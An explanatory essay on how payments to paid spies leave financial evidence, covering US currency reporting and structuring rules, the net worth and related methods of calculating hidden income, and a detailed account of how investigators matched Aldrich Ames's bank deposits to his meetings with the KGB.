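# Financial trails and unexplained affluence in catching paid spies

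## How paying a spy creates evidence

A paid spy passes secrets to a foreign intelligence service, or carries out tasks for it, in return for money. Receiving, storing and spending that money can leave evidence, and the spy cannot truthfully tell a bank, a tax inspector or a colleague where the money came from. In some cases this evidence exposed the spy. In others it only helped a prosecutor after investigators had found the spy by other means, or nobody looked at it until too late. Since the Cold War, payment methods have expanded from banknotes to bank transfers and cryptocurrency, and the prospect of AI systems that pay people for tasks again raises the question of how to trace payments.

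A source is a person who passes secrets or does tasks for an intelligence service. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was a source of the Soviet KGB and its Russian successor from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994. A handler is the officer who directs and pays a source. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Ames had himself handled two important Soviet sources for the CIA in New York in the late 1970s. The sponsor is the state or service that pays. American official papers often call the source an "agent" or "asset" and the handler a "case officer".

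Any payment passes through four stages: the sponsor obtains the money, the sponsor moves it to the source, the source keeps it, and the source spends it. Different people can see evidence at each stage.

### Obtaining and moving the money

Ames waited a month for his first payment. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there, containing sample information and a request for $50,000. On 15 May a KGB officer at the embassy passed him a note agreeing to the sum. Two days later Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat who acted as the KGB's go-between, gave him the $50,000 in cash.

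The first stage is the hardest for outsiders to see. Someone in the KGB had to approve the $50,000 and someone had to supply the banknotes, and intelligence services tend to keep records of such things. The CIA expected its own officers to account for their spending (Ames's supervisors in New York and Mexico complained that his accountings were late). The KGB seems to have kept records too. When Ames pleaded guilty, he acknowledged that by 1 May 1989 it had paid him over $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000. The likely witnesses are therefore the sponsor's own officers and clerks, and the other side mostly learns what they know when one of them defects. In August 1985, the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko told the CIA about cables he had seen concerning a source called "Robert", whom the CIA identified as its former employee Edward Lee Howard. The committee mentions no payments in those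 cables, but a defector could tell investigators about payment records in the same way.

A sponsor that needs dollars may also leave a record outside its own files. Under the current US rule, set out in the eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 as well as deposits. A separate statute, listed in the law firm Willkie's *The Bank Secrecy Act*, covers reports on money entering or leaving the country. A border officer who finds undeclared cash on a courier learns the courier's name and the amount, though probably not the intended recipient.

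At the second stage the money has to reach the source, most simply at a meeting. Meetings have witnesses, and Ames's also involved paperwork. His superiors and the FBI had approved his contacts with Chuvakhin because the CIA believed he was assessing the Soviet as a possible source for the agency. Ames was supposed to report every contact, so some of the dates should have been in American files. Investigators later compared meetings with his bank deposits.

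A dead drop is a hidden place where one side leaves documents or money for the other to collect, so the two don't have to meet. The Justice Department alleged a recent example when it charged two people with working for China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors say that in January 2022 the two were in Guangzhou and arranged for others to leave a backpack with at least $10,000 in cash in a day-use locker at a recreational facility in Livermore, California. Newsday reported that the account came from an FBI affidavit, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman said he had no information about the case and that such allegations had "no facts or evidence".

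If the affidavit is right, the drop let the payer and the recipient avoid meeting, but it involved more people: two organisers in China and at least one other person in California, any of whom could talk to investigators. Organising the drop from another continent would probably also have required messages, which investigators can sometimes obtain.

### Keeping it

The source now has to put the money somewhere. It can stay with the sponsor, like the $900,000 that the KGB set aside for Ames. This creates no bank record in the source's own country and no visible wealth, but the source has to trust the sponsor and can't use the money in the meantime. If the source keeps cash at home, others in the household may see it and investigators with a warrant can find it. Most people who want to use a large sum eventually take some of it to a bank, where it is subject to rules that Congress aimed at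 drug traffickers and tax evaders.

Know-your-customer rules require financial firms to establish who their customers are. A person who opens a bank account must, for example, give a name and address that the bank can verify. The duty continues after the account is open. The National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that banks must understand the customer relationship, build a risk profile and watch for suspicious transactions. A bank may therefore know that a customer is a government employee on a fixed salary, which would make a large cash deposit look odd.

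A US bank must file a currency transaction report on cash transactions above $10,000, so a source who deposits $12,000 in banknotes causes the bank to file one. The bank asks for identification and records the person's name, address and taxpayer number, and the transaction details. The rule goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a GAO audit for Congress, traces the $10,000 threshold to a 1972 Treasury regulation, since the Act itself named none. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a summary by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, less exactly lists the figure among the Act's own requirements.

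The threshold has never changed. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, so the rule now applies to payments worth, in real terms, roughly a seventh of the original minimum. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that his department was working on higher thresholds.

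Structuring means splitting cash into smaller transactions to stay below the threshold for a currency transaction report. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers* gives the example of a man who sells his truck for $15,000 in cash, deposits $7,500 in the morning, and deposits the other $7,500 later that day with a different clerk. He commits a crime even though he came by the money honestly, because the offence is splitting the cash to evade the report. This helps investigators because a structuring charge doesn't require them to show that the cash came from a foreign service.

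The ban on structuring came later than the reporting requirement. Congress passed it in October 1986, in the Money Laundering Control Act, and it took effect on 27 January 1987, according to the Justice Department's *Structuring*. Before then, several federal appeals courts had held that splitting deposits was not a crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court weakened the ban by ruling, in *Ratzlaf v. United States*, that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Many pending prosecutions collapsed. Congress removed that requirement with effect from 23 September 1994, and since then it has been enough to prove that the defendant split the deposits to avoid the report.

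Splitting deposits can also draw attention. Financial firms file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks linked to crime. A bank might file one on a salaried customer who deposits $9,000 in cash on three days of the same week. The FFIEC, the council that writes the manual for American bank examiners, describes structuring as one of the suspected crimes that banks most commonly report. When Ames took his first $50,000 in May 1985, a bank had to report a large cash deposit, but federal law did not yet expressly forbid a customer to split one. Banks at the time used an older criminal referral form. The modern suspicious activity report came later, with an Act of 1992.

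Both kinds of report go to FinCEN. Police forces and federal agencies that have signed an access agreement can search them, as can financial regulators and intelligence agencies. The tax service's criminal investigators also use them. A source's colleagues and neighbours have no access to the reports but can see the spending.

### Spending it

Unexplained affluence is wealth or spending that a person's known lawful income cannot account for. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but bought a new Jaguar and a $540,000 house in Arlington with cash. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that these purchases had apparently raised no questions at the CIA by the time the FBI's affidavit made them public in 1994.

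Spending can create formal records as well as gossip. *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) requires any trade or business that receives more than $10,000 in currency, in one transaction or several related ones, to report it. Congress extended cash reporting to car dealers and people who handle property closings in 1988. A tax office also has a record of the person's declared income and can compare it with any purchases it learns about.

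Affluence is unexplained only once someone has compared a person's spending with their income, and few people know both. A car dealer knows the price of the car but has little reason to ask about the buyer's salary, while the employer's payroll staff know the salary but never see the car. Colleagues can make a fair guess at both, which makes them valuable witnesses, but they are also the people most likely to have heard an innocent explanation.

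Ames had an innocent explanation for wealth before the KGB had paid him anything. In 1984 he told the CIA that he intended to marry Rosario Casas, a Colombian, and the agency's security office interviewed five of her friends and associates as part of a background check. Some of them said that she came from a prominent, wealthy family. The CIA made no financial checks in Colombia to confirm this, but from then on its own files contained a reason why a middle-ranking officer might live well. An inheritance or a spouse's money explains a great deal of real affluence, so it is not foolish to accept such a story, but the CIA should have tested it for an employee whose work gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers.

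### Lead, corroboration or proof

Financial evidence can serve three purposes in a spy case. It can be a lead that points investigators to someone nobody suspected, corroboration that strengthens suspicion of an existing suspect, or proof that shows a court the payment took place. The same document can serve all three purposes.

Suppose a source deposits $12,000 in cash the day after meeting his handler, and the bank files a currency transaction report. The report is close to useless as a lead. American financial institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and nearly all concern people who are not spies. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 per cent of these through FinCEN's search system in that period. The audit did not cover intelligence agencies' use of the reports, so the figure may understate the interest of spy-catchers.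 Nothing on the form distinguishes the source's $12,000 from a restaurant's takings or the price of a used car. A suspicious activity report is a better lead because the bank has already picked out the customer, but the bank usually suspects tax evasion or money laundering.

The same form is far easier to use for corroboration. If an agency has lost secrets and has listed the employees who knew them, investigators can search the database for each name. They then have to distinguish the spy only from the other people on the list, rather than from millions of depositors, so it becomes practical to check each innocent explanation. But the search requires a list, which normally comes from non-financial evidence.

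To prove espionage, a prosecutor who knows whose deposit it is must still connect it with the sponsor, because a jury cannot convict someone of espionage for having $12,000. The date of the deposit is the valuable part of the report if there is separate evidence of a meeting the day before. Without such evidence, the prosecutor can show only unexplained affluence and perhaps a tax offence.

All of this depends on there being money to find, and often there is very little. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* analyses a US Defense Security Service database of 148 Americans involved in espionage between 1945 and 1998. Money was a motive for nearly three quarters of those who volunteered. Yet of the 115 people whose receipts the database could estimate, 51 received nothing and another 30 received no more than $10,000. So for about 70 per cent of them, the sponsor's money could not have produced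 a currency transaction report, even if they had deposited it all at once. Only 12 received $100,000 or more, according to Fischer's table (her text says ten).

These figures cover only spies who were caught, many of them early. The authorities intercepted 39 of the 148 at their first attempt, before a sponsor had much reason to pay them. Long-serving spies who were never identified are missing from the data, and they may well have earned more. Even small sums can attract attention. The volunteers in the database most often began spying between the ages of 20 and 24, and a few thousand unexplained dollars may stand out to others in a barracks, even though no bank would ever report them.

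## Calculating hidden income from assets and spending

When colleagues suspect that someone is living beyond their salary, tax investigators can calculate the hidden income from that person's assets and spending, even if nobody witnessed a payment. Prosecutors used one such method in the 1931 Al Capone tax case to support direct evidence of undeclared income, and it later became routine in much smaller cases.

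Investigators prefer direct proof of hidden income. The IRS's *Methods of Proof* (2024), a manual for the US tax agency's criminal investigators, recommends identifying particular receipts that a person left off a tax return, such as a customer's cheques. A handler who pays in cash rarely leaves such records, so investigators have to work backwards from what the suspect did with the money. They have three main ways of doing this.

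### The three formulas

The net worth method estimates a person's hidden income by adding the growth in their net worth (assets minus debts) to their spending, then subtracting their known income.

*hidden income = (closing net worth − opening net worth) + spending − known income*

Known income includes salary and nontaxable money, such as most gifts and inheritances. The full tax version also adjusts for deductions and exemptions. Investigators value assets at their purchase price, so a rise in house prices doesn't look like hidden income. The method works best on someone who saves money or buys lasting things, and the IRS uses it most often when a person's financial records are missing, inadequate or withheld.

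The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* recommends the expenditure method for people who accumulate few assets because they spend their money on food, holidays, travel or gifts to others.

*hidden income = money spent or applied − non-taxable funds − declared income*

Money "applied" includes money used to buy assets or pay off debts. The method is the net worth calculation rearranged, but investigators can leave out any asset or debt that didn't change, which makes it easier to explain to a jury. They still have to know what the person owned at the start, because someone can pay for an extravagant year by selling shares or emptying a savings account.

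The bank deposits method is based on the observation that a person can only spend, deposit or hoard money.

*hidden income = deposits + cash spending + increase in cash on hand − deposits and cash that are not new income − declared income*

The items to subtract include transfers between the person's own accounts, loans, gifts and cash withdrawals. Otherwise, investigators would count $1,000 twice if the person withdrew it and spent it. The method suits someone who deposits most of their income but keeps poor records. To count an unidentified deposit as income, investigators also need evidence that the person had a business or other activity that produced income, and normally that the deposits were regular.

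The IRS has a fourth method for cases such as bribery and drug dealing, in which all the hidden income arrives as cash. Investigators subtract a person's known sources of cash from all their uses of cash. The method seems to fit spies paid in banknotes, who are in much the same position as bribed officials, but courts are less familiar with it and the agency reserves it for cases where the other methods won't work.

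### A clerk with a new car

Suppose a records clerk at a defence agency earns $40,000 a year after tax. She owns a house with a mortgage, has some savings and owes money on a credit card. In the second year she buys a car, partly with a loan. All the figures are invented.

| | Start | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House, at cost | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
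| Car, at cost | 0 | 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Savings | $4,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 |
| Cash at home | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Mortgage | −$150,000 | −$146,000 | −$126,000 | −$106,000 |
| Car loan | 0 | 0 | −$20,000 | −$5,000 |
| Card debt | −$9,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 | 0 |
| **Net worth** | **$26,000** | **$34,000** | **$72,000** | **$112,000** |
| Increase in the year | | $8,000 | $38,000 | $40,000 |
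| Plus living costs | | $32,000 | $34,000 | $36,000 |
| Less take-home pay | | −$40,000 | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| **Unexplained** | | **0** | **$32,000** | **$36,000** |

The clerk's pay covers everything she spends in the first year. Over the next two years, $68,000 of what she spends comes from another source. Her car is the only purchase a colleague would notice, and it accounts for less than half of that sum. Most of the money goes toward paying off debts, which her colleagues can't see.

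Her living costs already include what she bought on her credit card, and any unpaid balance appears as a debt, so an investigator who also added her payments to the card company would count the same purchases twice. Loan interest also belongs in living costs, but repayments of the sum borrowed do not, because they already show up as a smaller debt.

The expenditure method gives the same answer. Over three years the clerk spent $30,000 on the car and $102,000 on living expenses, saved $8,000, and paid $44,000 off the mortgage and $9,000 off the card, for a total of $193,000. Subtracting the $5,000 she still owes on the car and the $120,000 she earned leaves $68,000 unexplained.

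For the bank deposits method, suppose her accounts received $165,000, made up of her $120,000 pay, $40,000 in cash and a $5,000 transfer from another of her own accounts. She also spent $43,000 in cash, of which $15,000 came from withdrawals. Adding the deposits and cash spending gives $208,000. Subtracting the transfer, the withdrawals and her pay again leaves $68,000. All three calculations would include the $40,000 even if she had deposited it a few hundred dollars at a time and no bank had filed a currency transaction report.

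The three answers would differ in practice because nobody can document every meal and tank of petrol. An error of $3,000 a year in the clerk's living costs would hardly matter against $68,000, but it could hide payments as small as those most of the spies in Fischer's figures received, if they were paid at all. The calculation would also normally miss money the sponsor was holding for the spy.

### Cash hoards, gifts and inheritances

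The clerk might claim that she began with another $50,000 in a box at home, saved over many years, and has now spent it. If so, her opening net worth was $76,000, the increase over three years was only $36,000, and the unexplained sum falls from $68,000 to $18,000. If investigators miss an asset at the start and the person has used it up by the end, its full value appears as income. If the $50,000 is still in the box, the result doesn't change, because the money is added to both the opening and closing figures.

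This is why suspects so often claim to have had a cash hoard. The IRS tells its investigators to ask where the cash was kept, how the person accumulated it, who knew about it, and whether anyone counted it and in what denominations. They should also ask to see it and check whether the container could have held that much. Past financial habits are useful evidence too, because a person with $50,000 in a box has little reason to carry $9,000 of card debt, as the clerk did.

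Investigators can also calculate the most cash a person could have hoarded. In an example from the manual, a person had $105,000 available over six years and spent $50,000 on living, which left at most $55,000 for assets, debt payments or cash. Investigators had already traced $52,000 to assets the person still owned or debts paid off, so the cash hoard could not have exceeded $3,000.

If the clerk received a $20,000 gift from an aunt, investigators add it to her known income, and the unexplained sum falls from $68,000 to $48,000. They should interview the aunt, check whether she could afford the gift and look for a gift tax return. An inheritance of $75,000 would cover the full $68,000, and probate records should confirm it. But if the inheritance arrived in the third year, it can't have paid for what she bought in the second, unless she borrowed against it.

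A spouse's money complicates the calculation. If the clerk's husband received the inheritance and the couple own the house together, counting only her salary will make her look guilty. Investigators have to trace which money paid for what, or calculate the couple's income together and then subtract his share.

### The safeguards in *Holland*

Marion Holland and his wife bought a hotel, bar and restaurant soon after the start of 1946. Prosecutors calculated that the couple had begun with a net worth of $19,152.59. Within three years it grew by $113,185.32, while they reported taxable income of $31,265.92. The Hollands replied that they had already owned about $113,000 in currency and a large number of shares. They said they had saved most of the cash before 1933 and kept it, largely in $100 bills, at various times in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box.

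The government had no direct evidence that the hoard didn't exist, so it showed how the couple had lived while they supposedly owned it. They had lost a café business, left $35,000 of debts unpaid and lost their household furniture over a balance of $92.20. They had lived apart for about eight years to save money. After 1946 they bought things in instalments and with small bills. Tax returns going back to 1913 showed too little income for large savings. A jury convicted both of evading tax for 1948 but acquitted the husband on the charges for 1946 and 1947.

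In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions but called the net worth method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that courts had to examine its use closely. An honest person may be unable to reconstruct years of their own finances, and a jury shown a neat chart of the figures may assume that they prove a crime.

The Court therefore required prosecutors to establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty. This can take a lot of work. In a later case that the IRS cites as an example of thoroughness, an investigator canvassed 47 banks, 71 brokerage firms and 13 lenders. The appeals court in *Merritt v. United States* added that the opening figure must account for every asset the government knows about.

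Prosecutors must also pursue any lead from the accused that investigators can reasonably check and that would show innocence if true. If they don't, a judge may treat the explanation as true and refuse to send the case to the jury. The Hollands' leads included the sale of two cafés in the 1920s and an exchange of gold in 1933. Investigators had not checked them, but the Court found these events too remote to affect the figures for 1946.

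The third requirement is evidence that the growth came from taxable income. The Hollands' hotel was a likely source, because it seemed busier than before, yet they reported about a quarter of the previous management's profits and had destroyed the till records. The Court later explained in *United States v. Massei* (1958) that prosecutors don't need to show a likely source if they rule out every non-taxable one. Either way, they must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, with separate evidence that the person deliberately understated their income.

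### Using the method to look for a spy

A prosecutor can win a tax case without identifying who paid the defendant. Bribes are taxable, so a large unexplained sum can support a tax charge against a spy. Prosecutors charged Jerry Whitworth, a US Navy radioman in John Walker's spy ring, with tax offenses as well as espionage. But the calculation shows only income of unknown origin. The clerk's $68,000 could have come from a foreign service, a drug dealer or undeclared weekend work. Even for Ames, investigators could not have established from the $1,326,310 they eventually calculated alone that the KGB had paid him or that the money was for secrets.

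Questioning a suspect about money is also riskier for spy-catchers than it usually is for tax investigators. Suspects are the best source on their own opening cash, gifts and inheritances, and the IRS wants its investigators to ask about them early. In an espionage inquiry, those questions might warn a guilty suspect, who could stop meeting the handler or flee. But investigators who don't ask may spend months on a discrepancy that an innocent employee could have explained with a single document.

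The CIA investigated such an employee in 1988 and 1989, while trying to discover why the KGB had caught so many of the agency's Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986. Ames had betrayed many of them, but the agency didn't yet know it. The employee worked in the division that ran operations against the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and had access to some of the lost cases. He had a history of trouble with polygraph tests. In 1988, a colleague reported that he was spending more than his salary could explain.

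The agency's Office of Security opened a financial investigation, which confirmed the colleague's claim that the employee had spent far more than he earned. He then showed that the money came from his spouse's inheritance. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA nevertheless removed him from sensitive operations. The committee gives no reason, though his polygraph record may have counted against him. Proof of an inheritance that covered the whole gap would have settled a tax case, but it couldn't clear him of spying, because someone with a legitimate source of money can still be a spy. In the autumn of 1989 investigators had no leads left but still couldn't entirely dismiss his involvement. The case later proved to be unrelated to the losses.

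The inquiry lasted a year and diverted the only investigator whom the CIA had assigned to the lost sources, who was already overstretched. By October 1988 he had also reviewed the access of 90 employees in another CIA office, where the agency suspected a separate KGB penetration. The person flagged by the financial test had real unexplained affluence and access to some of the relevant secrets, but the money came from an inheritance.

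## Aldrich Ames: deposits matched to meetings

In November 1989, after the inquiry into the inherited money had run out of leads, a CIA employee reported that another colleague, Aldrich Ames, seemed to be living beyond his means. This time the money came from the KGB. Investigators didn't ask the banks for Ames's records until June 1992. By August they had compared his deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and they suspected he was the spy.

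The most detailed official account available to the public is probably the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), which relies heavily on a longer report by the CIA's Inspector General. It also includes a jail interview with Ames by Senator Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman.

### Cash in Virginia and Zurich

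Ames first approached the KGB because he was in debt. Under his divorce agreement he owed his first wife $12,600, payable in monthly instalments, and took on $33,350 of credit card and other debts, so the $50,000 he asked for would have covered both. He later said that he had meant to make only one sale, of information he considered worthless. But in June 1985, a month after he collected the money, he gave Sergey Chuvakhin documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important Soviet sources. He asked for nothing in return, because he knew the KGB would pay.

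From then on, Ames received $20,000 to $50,000 at a time, usually over lunch. He told DeConcini that he and Chuvakhin exchanged shopping bags and never spoke about what they were doing. Late in 1985, the KGB told him that it had also set aside $2 million for him.

Ames kept the cash in a safe deposit box and paid it into his Virginia bank account as he needed it, typically $5,000 to $7,000 at a time to avoid currency transaction reports. But at least twice, in 1985 and 1986, he deposited more than $10,000 at once.

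Ames worked in Rome from July 1986 to July 1989, and the payments there were just as large. He opened two accounts at Credit Suisse in Zurich, one in his own name and one in his mother-in-law's, with himself as trustee. He carried the cash to Switzerland himself and deposited at least $950,000 in those three years, including more than $300,000 on one occasion. American currency reports didn't cover deposits in Zurich, and Swiss secrecy law protected the accounts. But Ames wanted to spend much of the money in Virginia, so he had to transfer it there, which left records at an American bank. According to the court papers quoted in *Millions Said Paid to CIA Spy* (1994), he and his wife Rosario wired more than $1 million to their Virginia accounts between 1986 and 1993, mostly from Credit Suisse.

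### A rich family in Colombia

The largest purchase was the house in Arlington, which Ames bought in August 1989 for $540,000 in cash, without a mortgage. The money came by wire from Switzerland through other financial institutions. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the sale attracted the attention of local estate agents. The couple then spent $99,000 on improvements. They also bought two apartments and a farm in Colombia, and paid $455,000 to credit card companies over eight years.

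Ames bought a white Jaguar worth about $49,500 when he returned from Rome, and in January 1992 he traded it in for a new one. He later called the second Jaguar his greatest financial indiscretion and the only time he had flaunted his money. However, investigators didn't notice there had been two Jaguars until they were well into analyzing his finances.

Ames explained his wealth by saying that Rosario came from a rich family. Her family was upper class and well known in Colombia, but it wasn't wealthy. Ames told DeConcini that any of her relatives would have said it had no fortune, and he worried that a colleague might mention it in front of her.

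He also gave several explanations for the money. Colleagues heard that Rosario had an inheritance and a share in a family business that still produced money. The couple told their title insurance agent that an inheritance had paid for the house, but Ames told close friends that her uncle had bought it to celebrate the birth of their son. In case anyone at the CIA asked, he had a notarised letter describing the house as a gift from his mother-in-law. He told Rosario that an old friend from Chicago had lent him the first $50,000 and was now paying him commission to manage investments in Europe.

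Anyone who had compared two or three of these versions would have had good reason to investigate further, but each colleague heard only one, and it sounded plausible. In Rome, one officer thought Ames's spending "blatantly excessive", and the security officer raised it with the senior CIA officer there. The story about Rosario's family seems to have settled the matter, and nobody recorded the concern in Ames's personnel or security file.

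### The tip and the Treasury's three records

The colleague who reported Ames in November 1989 knew him well enough to reject the story that his money came from Rosario's family. Ames had seemed short of money before Rome, and her family wasn't wealthy. The colleague also knew about the lost Soviet sources and that Ames had had access to their cases, so the tip came with a reason to think his unexplained affluence mattered.

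The case went to the investigator who had handled the inheritance inquiry, a junior and largely self-trained officer who was still the only one assigned to such cases. He searched property records and found the price of the house but no mortgage. He also asked the US Customs Service about any currency transactions involving Ames, and in January 1990 the Treasury Department reported three. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, they were a cash deposit of $13,000 in 1985, another of $15,000 in 1986, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107 when Ames came back from Rome. The investigator's memo, written later that year, gives slightly different figures: $15,660 in October, apparently of 1985, and $13,500 on 18 February 1986.

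The Treasury had held the two deposit records for about four years while the CIA tried to find out how the KGB had identified the CIA's sources. But the CIA had no names to search for because it had not yet listed the employees who knew about the lost cases.

The Treasury's records also showed little of the money. The two deposits came to about $28,000, or 6 per cent of the $487,100 in cash that the couple eventually paid into local accounts. Ames had kept nearly all the rest out of currency transaction reports by making most deposits below $10,000, but the bank's own records showed it.

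The bank may have noticed the pattern itself. *CIA Overlooked Red Flag From Ameses' Bank*, published in the Los Angeles Times a month after the arrest, reported that the agency had missed a warning from the couple's bank. If the warning concerned their cash deposits, it would have been a better lead than the three Treasury records.

### Two years of delay

The investigator now knew that Ames had bought a $540,000 house without a mortgage, had made three large cash transactions and had had access to the lost cases. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned in March 1990, his superiors sent him abroad to interview a source about a different suspected spy, and then to Europe to assess what the newly opened East German intelligence files might reveal. In August a defector claimed that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the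 1970s. The CIA and FBI spent more than a year investigating that claim before deciding it was unreliable.

In September 1990 the investigator ordered a credit check on the Ameses. It showed nothing unusual but listed the local banks where Ames had accounts. The obvious next step was to ask those banks for his statements. The CIA already had legal authority to do this, but officials in its Office of Security later said they hadn't known about it.

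Instead, the investigator wrote to the Office of Security on 5 December 1990 to request a new background investigation and a polygraph test. He described the house, the Jaguar and the three transactions, and pointed out that Ames had had access to operations the KGB later broke up. He also suggested innocent explanations: an inheritance or insurance payment from Ames's mother, money from his in-laws, or loans from his credit union. He asked the office to act quickly because Ames now worked in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, and his managers were running out of work to give him that didn't require greater access to secrets.

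The investigators then checked these explanations badly. The Office of Security looked at the credit union account and found that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards the Jaguar, which made the car seem more ordinary. It didn't ask any other financial institution for records. Nobody checked whether Ames's mother had left him money, because she had been a schoolteacher and had died in 1986, three years before the affluence appeared. That was a reasonable guess, but it assumed the affluence was recent, and nobody had tried to establish when his finances had changed. Doing so would have pointed to 1985.

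The background investigation was much better. By 12 April 1991, Ames's current and former colleagues had told investigators that his salary couldn't explain his spending, that he had paid cash for his house, and that he didn't try to hide his wealth. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then withdrew the remark. The security officer who reviewed these interviews nevertheless decided they had no implications for counterintelligence.

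Ames took his polygraph test on the same day, before the examiner could see the interviews. The CIA had waited for a routine test to avoid alarming him, and for the same reason the examiner asked only the standard questions about money. Ames volunteered that he had money from his mother-in-law and some lucrative investments. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a different version from FBI agent Leslie Wiser, who testified in court in March 1994 that Ames was asked about the house and claimed an inheritance from his father-in-law. The first session suggested deception about contacts with foreigners, but Ames passed a second session four days later. The first examiner wrote that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

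The CIA finally looked into Rosario's family in July 1991. An officer in Bogotá reported that they were well known, politically connected and financially stable, had a company dealing in real estate and imports, and had once donated land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. The officer had very little information to go on, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later called the CIA's efforts to check the family's finances "shoddy and ineffective". Even if accurate, the report showed only that the family might have been able to afford a large gift. Nobody had established that they gave one or traced the money for the house to them. Reassured by the report and by a polygraph Ames had passed, the investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn.

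A sensible fear of alerting Ames contributed to this result, but the CIA could have obtained his bank records without questioning him. Asking him might not have helped much. He told the CIA's Inspector General that he had prepared for questions about the house and wouldn't have been terribly alarmed by them, and he had the gift letter ready.

### From 198 names to one

Meanwhile, a separate effort had started from the lost cases instead of the money. In the summer of 1991, the CIA and FBI formed a joint unit with two members from each agency. By August it had identified 198 CIA employees who had access to the cases, and it selected 29 of them for closer attention.

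The members admitted that the selection relied more on judgment than on method. Those from the CIA, who knew many of the employees, tended to choose officers who had problems or aroused their suspicion. The FBI members mostly didn't know the employees, so they went by who had had access. Ames was on everyone's list. He was near the top of several because of his access and the unanswered questions about his money, although some members suspected others more.

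The unit interviewed Ames in November 1991, as it did others on the list, without suggesting that he was under suspicion. It searched the CIA's operational records and found his reports on Chuvakhin from 1985 and 1986, along with a July 1986 cable in which the CIA passed on an FBI query about contacts that Ames hadn't reported. Headquarters had replied that there had been three brief contacts and promised that Ames would send details from Rome, but he never did.

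The FBI had better records, but they took longer to find. An FBI member of the unit found nothing about the meetings in the bureau's headquarters files. Well into 1992, officials searched the files of the FBI's Washington field office, which had been monitoring the contacts, and found many meetings that Ames had never officially reported. The bureau eventually identified more than 14 between May 1985 and July 1986.

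In the spring of 1992, the unit returned to Ames's finances. The CIA requested information from his banks and credit card companies under the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which governs official access to bank customers' records. The first letters went out in June, 31 months after the colleague's tip and nearly ten months after the list of 29. The card companies replied that month. The Ameses had been charging as much as $20,000 to $30,000 a month, and some of the charges were for foreign trips that Ames hadn't reported to the CIA.

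In August a financial institution disclosed that hundreds of thousands of dollars had gone into Ames's accounts since 1985. Further inquiries brought the total to about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash, none of it from his salary.

### Comparing the dates

When investigators compared the dates of Ames's bank deposits with the records of his meetings, they found that many of the deposits followed meetings with Chuvakhin. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) describes large cash deposits on the next business day after several meetings in 1985 and 1986.

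The FBI's sworn affidavit supporting the arrest includes an example from February 1986. Time's *Double Agent* reported that Ames had scheduled a meeting with a Soviet contact on or about 14 February and didn't report it to the CIA. The next day, according to the magazine, he and Rosario made four cash deposits totalling $24,000. The 14th was a Friday and the following Monday was a public holiday, so the next business day was Tuesday the 18th, the date of the $13,500 deposit in the investigator's memo. That deposit may have been part of the $24,000. If so, the investigator had known about it since January 1990 but lacked the meeting date that would have made it meaningful.

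Later deposits followed the same pattern:

| Contact with the KGB or its successor | Deposits that followed |
|---|---|
| Washington, about 14 February 1986 | $24,000 in four cash deposits, reportedly the next day |
| Vienna, June 1990 | $34,825 and $29,850 into two Swiss accounts on 22 June |
| Caracas, October 1992 | $86,700 in 12 cash deposits, each under $10,000 |
| Dead drop near Washington, about 30 May 1993 | About $22,800 between 1 and 7 June |
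| Dead drop, July 1993 | About $16,500 between 20 July and 4 August |
| Bogotá, 1–2 November 1993 | About $43,200 between 3 and 10 November |

Only the first row is from the period investigators used to identify Ames. The last four came after they had made the match, and helped to confirm it. The Caracas deposits also explain why published figures for that trip differ. The Los Angeles Times reported $58,500 in eight transactions of $1,700 to $8,500, which are probably the eight deposits he made at Dominion Bank. That would leave $28,200 for the other four, at Riggs National Bank.

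Several deposits on the business day after a meeting are much harder to explain as coincidence than one. There were about 290 business days between mid-May 1985 and July 1986, so even if the timing of Ames's deposits had been unrelated to the 14 meetings, roughly one in 20 would have fallen on the business day after one of them.

The dates also ruled out other explanations that had protected Ames. The CIA's Inspector General observed that until then his wealth could have come from Rosario's family, or even from smuggling drugs or emeralds in Colombia. But her family would have had no reason to send money whenever Ames had lunch with a particular Soviet diplomat. Comparing the dates of deposits and meetings could also distinguish him from the employee with the inheritance.

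In October 1992 the unit learned that most of the wire transfers had come from an account in Ames's name at Credit Suisse. By then its members were relatively certain he was a spy. Yet they didn't begin briefing the FBI's leadership until January 1993, and the bureau waited for the unit's final report in March before assembling an investigative team. It formally opened its investigation of Ames on 12 May.

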